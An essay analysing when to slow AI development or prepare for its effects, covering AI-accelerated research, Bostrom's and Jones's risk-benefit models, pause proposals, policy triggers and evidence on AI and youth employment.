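Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²). New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

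Faster research brings help sooner but leaves less time to prepare. Suppose that, without the speedup, AI able to help make a pathogen would appear in four years and AI able to manage the threat in eight. A national detection network takes three years to build, however fast AI improves.

| | Old pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help make a pathogen | Year 4 | Year 2 |
| AI can manage the threat | Year 8 | Year 4 |
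| Time without protection if building starts now | None | 1 year |
| Time without protection if building starts in a year | None | 2 years |

If the government puts off building for a year, it can still finish in time at the old pace, but at double the pace it finishes the network just as AI makes it unnecessary, after two years with no protection. However, the faster pace also shortens the dangerous period from four years to two, which counts in favour of deferral if the government has no other defence to offer.

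AI's dangers and the help it offers may not grow at the same rate. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica considers it unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. If AI improves fastest at tasks with clear answers, it will help with theorems sooner than with negotiations or public health.

A government that plans to start preparing once AI is nearly good enough also needs prompt information. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but they think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later. If the pace of AI progress doubled, developers would make as much progress in that time as they previously made in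 more than seven months.

### Objections to the paper

Critics who expect AI to take over object that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat alignment as one problem among many. They argue that if nobody can align superintelligence, other preparation is pointless, and the only useful thing to do is stop people from building it.

The value of preparing for other problems depends on the probability of an AI takeover, because the preparation helps only if humans stay in control. Someone who thinks a takeover is 90% likely should therefore value this preparation one-ninth as much as someone who thinks it is 10% likely. That may still be enough to justify a cheap measure, particularly if more money for alignment would achieve little. At 99%, the value falls to one-ninetieth of what it is at 10%, and stopping superintelligence looks far more urgent than preparing for its effects.

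Critics object more specifically to the suggestion that developers could bring the intelligence explosion forward. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that if researchers find better algorithms now, fewer sudden gains will remain for later, so change will be more gradual and people will have longer to benefit from good AI advice. Critics consider this reckless because nobody knows at what point AI would begin to improve itself rapidly without further help. Recent experience supports them. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose ways to slow the explosion, including compulsory testing before release, though they think such rules would probably need international agreement to work.

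Other readers doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one is more likely than not this century and possible within a decade, and they argue that much of the preparation costs little if it proves unnecessary. They give the example of precautions that take effect only if tests reveal a dangerous capability, which until then cost little more than the tests themselves. A vaccine factory is expensive from the start, so a government that builds one would also need to count the protection it offers against natural outbreaks.

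## How much is lost if preparation delays the benefits?

Building a vaccine factory costs money, but it does not postpone any of AI's benefits, and neither does training evaluators or patching hospital software. Other preparations do slow AI down, such as a pause in development or a rule requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people it could have saved will die during the delay. This can be a very strong argument against preparations that slow AI, but it does not apply to the others.

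### The 97% threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) analyzes the losses from delay in unusual detail. He puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His key moral assumption is that only the interests of people alive today count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later.

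In the simplest version, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

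(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

### When it pays to wait

Waiting can make the launch safer. In Bostrom's next version, people face a constant death rate of 2.5% a year (1/40) until the launch, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting pays as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

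(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best launch risk is about 19%. Starting from 50%, it takes a little over nine years to get there. That wait gives people alive today an expected 910 more years, compared with 700 if the launch happens at once.

Bostrom then discounts future years, counting each about 3% less than the one before. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18, so the now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 44%. He also accounts for better quality of life after the launch, which raises the threshold, and for diminishing returns to extra years of life, which lower it because most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

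The table adds these changes one at a time. The waits in the last column come from the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other figures follow from Bostrom's formulas.

| | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good after launch | And strongly diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even risk, now or never | 97% | 44% | 72% | 56% |
| Best wait from a 50% risk, if safety research cuts it by: | | | | |
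| 1% a year | None | 29 years | None | 7 years |
| 10% a year | 9 years | 11 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% a year | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 90% a year | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If safety improves very quickly, the risk is soon small and a long delay is unnecessary. Waiting may also reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths during the delay if safety barely improves. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, and most results in the table fit that conclusion. But when research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, applying a standard discount rate changes the best delay from none to 29 years. Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, so a government cannot use the model to set a date.

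The constant death rate also makes the losses from short delays look too large, because most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that time. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, while the model uses 2.5%. With a death rate of 0.75%, the nine-year wait in the first column would become 20 years. The right figure is between nine and 20 years, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

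The best launch date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, if risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain most from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster.

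### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He recommends this because he assumes safety research will be most productive just after AGI exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their research. Bostrom assumes this research will progress very rapidly for weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that.

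Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. A one-year pause before AGI exists might cut it to 18%, while a three-month pause once AGI exists might halve it to 10%. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is worth speeding up development to reach sooner the period when pausing reduces risk faster.

The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In Bostrom's model, dangerous systems usually fail safety tests and fairly safe ones usually pass, so the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. These tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are also useless if the people in charge will launch regardless of the result.

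Some preparation that does not slow AI can reduce what people lose by slowing it. Bostrom gives the example of medicine that is about to reduce age-related decline by 90%. Existing people would then lose no more by waiting 50 years for superintelligence than they would by waiting less than ten years at today's death rates. If AI short of AGI instead makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, people lose more from a long pause.

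### Objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future people, whose interests Bostrom treated as central in earlier work. Bostrom says the paper examines only one moral view, which Häggström thinks gives him a way to deny responsibility for reckless conclusions. Häggström also thinks the analysis misrepresents what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

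Readers of the forum edition raised similar objections. Jan Kulveit observed that a surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, while Bostrom's calculation leaves out the preferences of the people affected. Many people want their children to live happily and the world to continue, and counting years of life doesn't account for either wish. Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on very slim chances of immortality.

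In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex ethics, not the whole truth, and thinks it useful to examine one part at a time. He told Kulveit that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the decision. Concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He also argued that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations.

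Bostrom's defence of studying a single moral view is reasonable, but his conclusion does not hold for anyone who gives future people even a little weight. The nine-year wait gives existing people an expected 910 years. If they accepted 5% less, about 865 years, they could wait 16 years and launch with a risk of about 9%, instead of 19%, that nobody comes after them.

### Jones: when is more income worth the risk?

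Bostrom measures AI's benefits mainly in years of life, while the economist Charles Jones begins with income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In later work, he considers how much to spend on reducing that risk.

The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones measures the well-being that a person gets from annual consumption c as

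u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Death counts as zero well-being, and the constant ū gives value to being alive. The parameter γ measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the less a rich person gains from becoming richer. When γ is above 1, well-being cannot exceed ū, even with infinite income.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should stop when a year of life becomes worth more than ten years' consumption (10% divided by 1%). In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. How fast that ratio rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the ratio rises with the logarithm of consumption and reaches ten when consumption is 55 times as high. People should then use AI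 for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the ratio reaches ten after consumption has grown by just 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If the annual risk were 2%, people should stop at a ratio of five. Today's ratio is already higher than that, so they should not use AI at all.

In a second model, extinction is a one-off risk at launch. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

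| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life justifies more risk than extra income does because it directly offsets the risk of dying, while extra income soon adds little to people's wellbeing. This explains much of the gap between Jones's 2% and Bostrom's 97%. Someone who expects AI to make people rich should accept very little risk of extinction, while someone who expects it to make them live for centuries might accept a lot. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on predictions about medicine than on predictions about GDP.

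In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI brings only income, because extinction would destroy a long future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this result assumes that people must take the risk now or lose the benefit for ever. If they can launch later and more safely, future generations lose little by the delay and gain a much better chance of existing.

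Jones's key assumption is that the risk stays the same however long people wait. He acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results favour a pause in some cases.

Bostrom and Jones both treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same chance of dying in either case. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than either model allows.

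### What people learn by waiting and by using AI

People may also discover how dangerous a technology is, and whether that favours delay depends on how they find out. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about the danger as time passes. According to Jones's summary, the paper shows that delaying adoption can be best if the harm is partly irreversible.

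Whether waiting is worthwhile can depend on whether a dangerous technology can be withdrawn. Suppose a technology is 80% likely to be safe and earn €10 billion a year for ten years, and 20% likely to do €300 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = €20 billion. If a year's wait reveals whether it is safe, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = €72 billion. But if users could withdraw a dangerous technology after a year, with only €30 billion of damage, adopting it now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = €74 billion, slightly more than waiting.

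Joshua Gans (2025) assumes instead that people learn about harms through use, so they learn nothing by waiting a year. In the example with permanent damage, they could run a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale, which would earn €1 billion if the technology is safe or do €30 billion of damage if it isn't. If the trial succeeds, full adoption would earn another €90 billion. The trial is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 + 90) − 0.2 × 30, or about €67 billion, far more than immediate full adoption. However, a trial gives false reassurance if the harm appears only at full scale or after many years.

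Real technologies probably involve both kinds of learning, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them. The paper studies a company that may know more than the regulator and may also gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than society does. Its solution is an adjustable speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and changes it as evidence arrives.

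Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adjustable limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's. The limit is useful because the company has reasons to go too fast. If the company chooses to go more slowly than the limit allows, it is probably responding to bad news or to the value of being able to stop, and society benefits too. A tax, by contrast, could discourage the company from using a technology that turns out to be safe. Among rules with the same guarantee, the adjustable limit is also the only one that a regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

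The key assumption is that nobody can reverse the scaling-up. The regulator must also be able to see how far the company has gone and stop it. The proof supports the form of the rule but doesn't establish how fast AI should advance. The model also doesn't include a rival country that could overtake a company obeying the limit.

### Proposals to slow down

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked only for the tools that a slowdown would need. The objection that delay sacrifices benefits would apply only if a government used those tools.

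In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply only to the model's use in AI research, so hospitals and other customers could use it in the meantime. Its successor would probably be delayed by less than 90 days, since researchers could keep working with older models.

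Even a full 90-day delay is easy to justify in Bostrom's model. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces that risk to about 9.4%. With today's actual death rate, a reduction to 9.8% would be enough. Superintelligence could save at most about 15 million people in those 90 days, and only if it could stop all deaths from the day it arrived. The real number would be much smaller because treatments would have to go through clinical trials and manufacturing.

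The AI Futures Project has suggested stricter measures, including a nine-month lag on the models that companies use for AI research and a 1% limit on the existential risk that each company may create per month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines whether a company could obey such a risk limit without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stood still. It also expects the most dangerous period of development to last 18 months at full speed, which gives the leader 30 months in total.

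By the end of that period, the company has to reduce the danger by a factor of about 57. If it devoted all its computing power to safety, this would take about 17 months at the rate of progress Gan assumes. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples each year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. A cautious version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version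 delays development by 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1% over five years.

These figures, including the 75%, are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan's plan also assumes that early research will still protect much stronger models. Bostrom expects the best research to come after AGI exists, so he would put the pause at the end. If he is right, a company that follows Gan's plan could spend its spare months researching the wrong systems.

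*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. A 90-day wait, like compliance costs, is probably easier for a leading company to bear than for a small competitor. The objection could be correct even if the wait makes AI safer.

Bostrom has other worries about pauses. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. A national ban could push development into other countries or, if it exempts national security, into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. And a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom prefers that a leading company use some of its own lead to pause for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor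 catches up. He admits that current leads are only a few months, so the pause he recommends would be short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider all of this far too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they call for a global ban on advanced AI, because they think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their view is compatible with Bostrom's model. With a starting risk of 99% and strongly diminishing returns, the best wait is about 15 years if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, 51 years if it cuts the risk by 1% a year, and 335 years if it cuts the risk by 0.1% a year. If research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

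## When should an institution act before the evidence is in?

Few institutions can control how fast AI develops. A labour ministry or a hospital can only decide whether to prepare for AI's effects now or wait until they are clearer, and it usually has to decide with weak evidence. A common argument is that institutions should almost always act early, because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon.

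### The argument from unequal costs

Sarma and colleagues describe how people apply this argument to AI. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators may respond chaotically. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared early will only have paid for evaluators and monitoring sooner than necessary, which looks like a much smaller mistake.

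They nevertheless warn against relying too much on this comparison. The harm from preparing too much is easy to underestimate because it is spread across many people and often appears late, whereas the harm from failing to prepare is easy to see and people know whom to blame. Suppose a health ministry moves €50 million from cancer screening to planning for AI emergencies. Some patients will be diagnosed too late, but nobody will know which ones, and no inquiry will follow.

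The comparison can justify almost any expense. To decide how much to spend, an institution also has to estimate how likely the event is, how much damage a particular measure would avoid, and what it would lose by preparing late.

### A worked example

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2, and preparing for it costs €10 million and avoids €100 million of damage if it happens. Preparing now is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = €10 million.

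An institution could instead wait for a clear sign that the event has begun. It would then pay the 10 only if the event happens, but it would start late. If the damage builds up evenly over ten months from the day the sign appears, the institution suffers 10 in avoidable damage for each month it needs to get ready.

| Plan | Time from sign to readiness | Damage avoided if the event happens | Value of the plan |
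|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | None | 100 | 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 |
| Wait | 6 months | 40 | 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6 |
| Wait | 4 months | 60 | 0.2 × (60 − 10) = 10 |
| Wait | 1 month | 90 | 0.2 × (90 − 10) = 16 |
| Pay 2 now, then wait | 2 months | 80 | 0.2 × (80 − 10) − 2 = 12 |

The probability and size of the damage are the same in every row, so the decision depends on lead time. An institution that can get ready within four months of the warning sign should wait, and one that needs longer should prepare now.

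In the last row, an institution that would normally need six months spends 2 on the slow parts, such as drafting a law and agreeing contracts with suppliers, which cuts the delay to two months. This raises the value of waiting from 6 to 12, making waiting better than preparing fully now. A firm choosing whether to pilot a tool, deploy it or wait can use the same arithmetic.

The break-even point depends on the probability of the event. If the probability is 0.5, the institution should wait only if it can be ready within a month. If it is 0.05, preparing now has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, which is worse than doing nothing, even though the damage would be ten times the cost of preparing.

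The example also shows how the argument from unequal costs can go wrong. Suppose that, after spending the first 10, the institution could spend another 10 to avoid a further 20 of damage. The extra spending is worth 0.2 × 20 − 10 = −6. Being unprepared still costs far more than preparing, but that justifies only the first 10. Even the first 10 might be better spent elsewhere. If spending it on ordinary clinics would certainly avoid 25 of harm, the clinics are a better choice than preparing now, which avoids 20 on average.

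The same reasoning applies to very large catastrophes. A 0.1% chance of losing 1,000,000 is an expected loss of 1,000. If a proposed measure only lowers the probability to 0.099%, it avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is worth spending at most 10 on it, even though the total expected loss is much larger.

The value of waiting depends on how reliably the institution notices the sign to act. The table assumes it always does, so it often overstates that value. If the institution misses the sign one time in four and then never prepares, the value of waiting with a one-month delay falls from 16 to 12, which is still better than preparing now. The value of paying 2 first and then waiting falls from 12 to 8.5, so preparing now becomes better than that option.

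### Choosing a trigger

A trigger helps an institution notice when an indicator reaches an agreed level. For it to work, somebody has to measure the indicator often enough, and the institution needs the money and legal authority to act then.

The right indicator for when to act depends on the problem. For security, it is the first time a dangerous capability appears in testing. Sarma and colleagues add that a capability may have less effect than it seems to, because attackers also face practical obstacles. Evaluators therefore need to check whether it makes attacks easier to carry out.

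In their view, support for research and training needs no trigger. Research programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them whenever forecasts change is expensive. Help for workers can wait for observed economic effects, such as job losses and wage changes.

Sarma and colleagues warn against the argument from unequal costs but use it themselves for security. They say governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when planning for security, because being surprised by a dangerous capability does far more harm than building evaluation facilities too early. This is consistent with the worked example. Evaluation is cheap compared with the possible damage, and a government that starts hiring evaluators after the capability appears will be late. The argument is much weaker for an expensive measure that a ministry could introduce in a few weeks.

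AI's record gives reason to doubt that triggers will work by themselves. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the top of tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, and consumers adopted these systems very quickly. Sarma and colleagues point out that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. They think this is partly because people struggle to specify a meaningful threshold in advance and then disagree about its significance when AI crosses it. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

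They therefore caution against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, and prefer to use them for regular reassessment. But officials can reassess, conclude that the situation is complicated and do nothing, which is roughly what happened with the earlier milestones. An institution could make inaction harder by requiring a named official to publish a decision within, say, 30 days of the trigger, with reasons if the decision is to do nothing.

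Automatic action makes more sense when mistakes are easy to reverse and the indicator is reliable. Closing a laboratory because of one test score is a poor candidate, but extra unemployment payments are a good one, since a government can stop them after a false alarm and most of the money will have gone to people who needed it.

### Evidence on AI and jobs

Helping displaced workers is a useful test of these ideas because labour markets produce frequent statistics and the main forms of help take years to build. The most detailed evidence comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow a fixed set of companies, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how easily language models could take over their tasks.

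Researchers found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 89/110). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

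Employers caused the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, with at least as large a drop as among young workers in the least exposed occupations. The employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

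Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present these results as proof that AI caused the gap. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth. After the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. After they also allowed for interest rates and working from home, it was 8 points, and they could no longer rule out zero. The gap may have shrunk because graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI mainly affects graduate jobs, in which case adjusting for education hides some of its effect.

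The timing is also disputed. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They argue that employment fell later because companies that had already cut hiring did not replace people who left. Few companies were using AI heavily enough to explain a sudden change, and adoption among large businesses had reached only 12% by the third quarter of 2025.

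This is a good explanation of how the gap opened, but it does not easily explain why it kept widening until mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that exposed occupations gained ground during the pandemic and were back to roughly their earlier position by November 2022. They later fell below it. AI may therefore have prolonged a slowdown that began for other reasons, though the data cannot show how much of it AI caused.

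The sample overrepresents large companies and people in exposed occupations relative to the American workforce, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, similarly reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. Fewer contracts were ending too. Companies that said they used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

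The French study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net links the decline to remote work, arguing that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. In the American data, most of the difference between exposed and unexposed occupations remains after adjusting for remote work alone.

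The Canadian evidence is less clear. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) compared jobs that AI might replace with jobs that it is less likely to affect or more likely to assist. Employment generally grew in both groups from November 2022 to December 2025. Some of the differences they found began before AI tools were widely available. They could not separate AI's effect on recent trends from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States.

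A newer Statistics Canada study that looked directly at youth hiring found little evidence that AI is to blame for its decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes part of the deterioration in Canada's youth labour market to the slowing economy.

Even so, the Bank of Canada found that since 2019 unemployed people have had increasing difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. Workers in the two groups left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. In all three countries, then, the problem is mostly getting hired, although the Canadian comparison begins well before ChatGPT.

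The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. AI can replace workers, but it can also make them more productive and so increase demand for labour. Companies have not used AI widely or long enough to show which effect is larger.

### Which help for workers can wait?

A labour ministry may wait many years for proof that AI is destroying jobs, and it does not need that proof for some decisions. A person without work needs an income whether the cause is AI, interest rates or a trade dispute. The cause matters more when the ministry chooses a remedy. Jobs for young accountants will probably return if a weak economy has reduced hiring, but if AI has taken over the work of junior accountants, training more of them would be a mistake.

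Although new systems of support take years to build, each kind of help also has a part that a ministry can decide late.

| Kind of help | Build in advance | Decide when data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Law, payment software, room in the budget, rules for people with little work history | Size and length of payments |
| Retraining | Teachers, employer partnerships, a way to measure results | Which occupations to train for, and how many places to open |
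| Benefits that workers keep between jobs | Law, individual accounts, agreements on who pays | Temporary increases in public contributions |

Some preparations take too long to start once a crisis has begun, as the United States learned in 2020. When the pandemic closed businesses, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment payments. A percentage of each worker's lost wages would have been fairer, but many states' computer systems could not calculate it quickly. Many low-paid workers therefore received more than they had earned in their jobs. Replacing the software would have taken states longer than the weeks Congress needed to change the size of the payment.

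Building early can be worthwhile even if displacement is fairly unlikely. Suppose a ministry could spend €60 million on new payment software that would get help to 200,000 displaced workers 18 months sooner. At €1,200 a month each, that is €4.32 billion of support on time instead of late. If getting it on time is worth a tenth of that amount to workers, because they avoid expensive loans or losing their homes, the benefit is €432 million. The software is then worth buying if the chance of such displacement is above about 14% (60/432). The ministry does not have to set aside the €4.32 billion until the workers need it.

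The job statistics also show a weakness in unemployment insurance, which generally pays people who have lost a job after working for some time. The young people in the American and French studies are mostly missing out on jobs they were never offered, so many of them would receive nothing, however generous the payments were. A ministry that wants to reach them would need to change the eligibility rules or subsidise first jobs, either of which would require legislation.

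### Automatic payments

Some governments already tie help to labour statistics so that it can start without a new political decision. The American Extended Benefits programme typically extends unemployment payments by up to 13 weeks in states where insured unemployment is both high and rising. In the standard version, the insured unemployment rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

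The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a broader scheme in 2019. The US government would send money to households whenever the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Sahm designed the rule to detect recessions early, and the government could apply it without agreement on what caused the rise.

Neither scheme is well suited to the pattern in the payroll data. Extended Benefits depends on how many people claim insurance, so it does not count graduates who have never had a job. Sahm's rule would include graduates who are looking for work, but there are too few of them to affect it much. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the American sample fell by only 1.9% because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. That age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so the decline amounts to under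 0.2% of the sample's workers.

A slow rise in unemployment could also fail to trigger Sahm's rule, because the point of comparison moves. If unemployment rose by 0.4 percentage points every year, it would be two points higher after five years without ever triggering a payment. A government worried about gradual displacement could add a second rule that compares unemployment with a fixed year.

An institution could also use a narrower indicator as its trigger, such as the rate at which employers hire people under 26 in exposed occupations. It would need to choose carefully, because a trigger based on vacancies could have gone off in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. One based on wages would probably have missed the change, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted the number of young workers rather than their basic pay. One based on layoffs would also have missed it.

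Many governments lack timely data of this kind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a private company's records because the main American surveys either do not collect enough detail or include too few young workers in each occupation. A ministry that plans to wait for the data may therefore have to pay for them first. In the worked example, this small payment makes waiting worthwhile.

### Does retraining work?

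Retraining often helps unemployed people find work, but slowly. In *What Works?* (2018), the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined the results of more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the short run and became more positive two to three years after people finished. Programmes that taught skills showed larger gains over time than those that only pushed people to find work quickly.

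Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) examined Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program that offers training and income support to people who lose their jobs because of foreign competition. Officials differed in how readily they approved applications, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year than those who didn't.

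Retraining programmes take time to set up and to help participants, which is a reason to have good ones running before displacement begins. If a ministry needs two years to set up courses and participants need another two to benefit, a programme that starts after a wave of job losses will do little for the first four years. But a ministry that trains people too early may choose the wrong occupations, and faster AI progress makes that more likely. It can reduce the risk by paying for teachers and building contacts with employers now, while keeping the courses short and easy to change.

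The American payroll study is a tentative guide to what those courses should teach. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on written, standardised knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on skills learned by practice. Classroom courses mainly teach the first kind, so subsidised first jobs and apprenticeships might be a better choice for young people whom employers have stopped hiring, though the payroll data do not test this.

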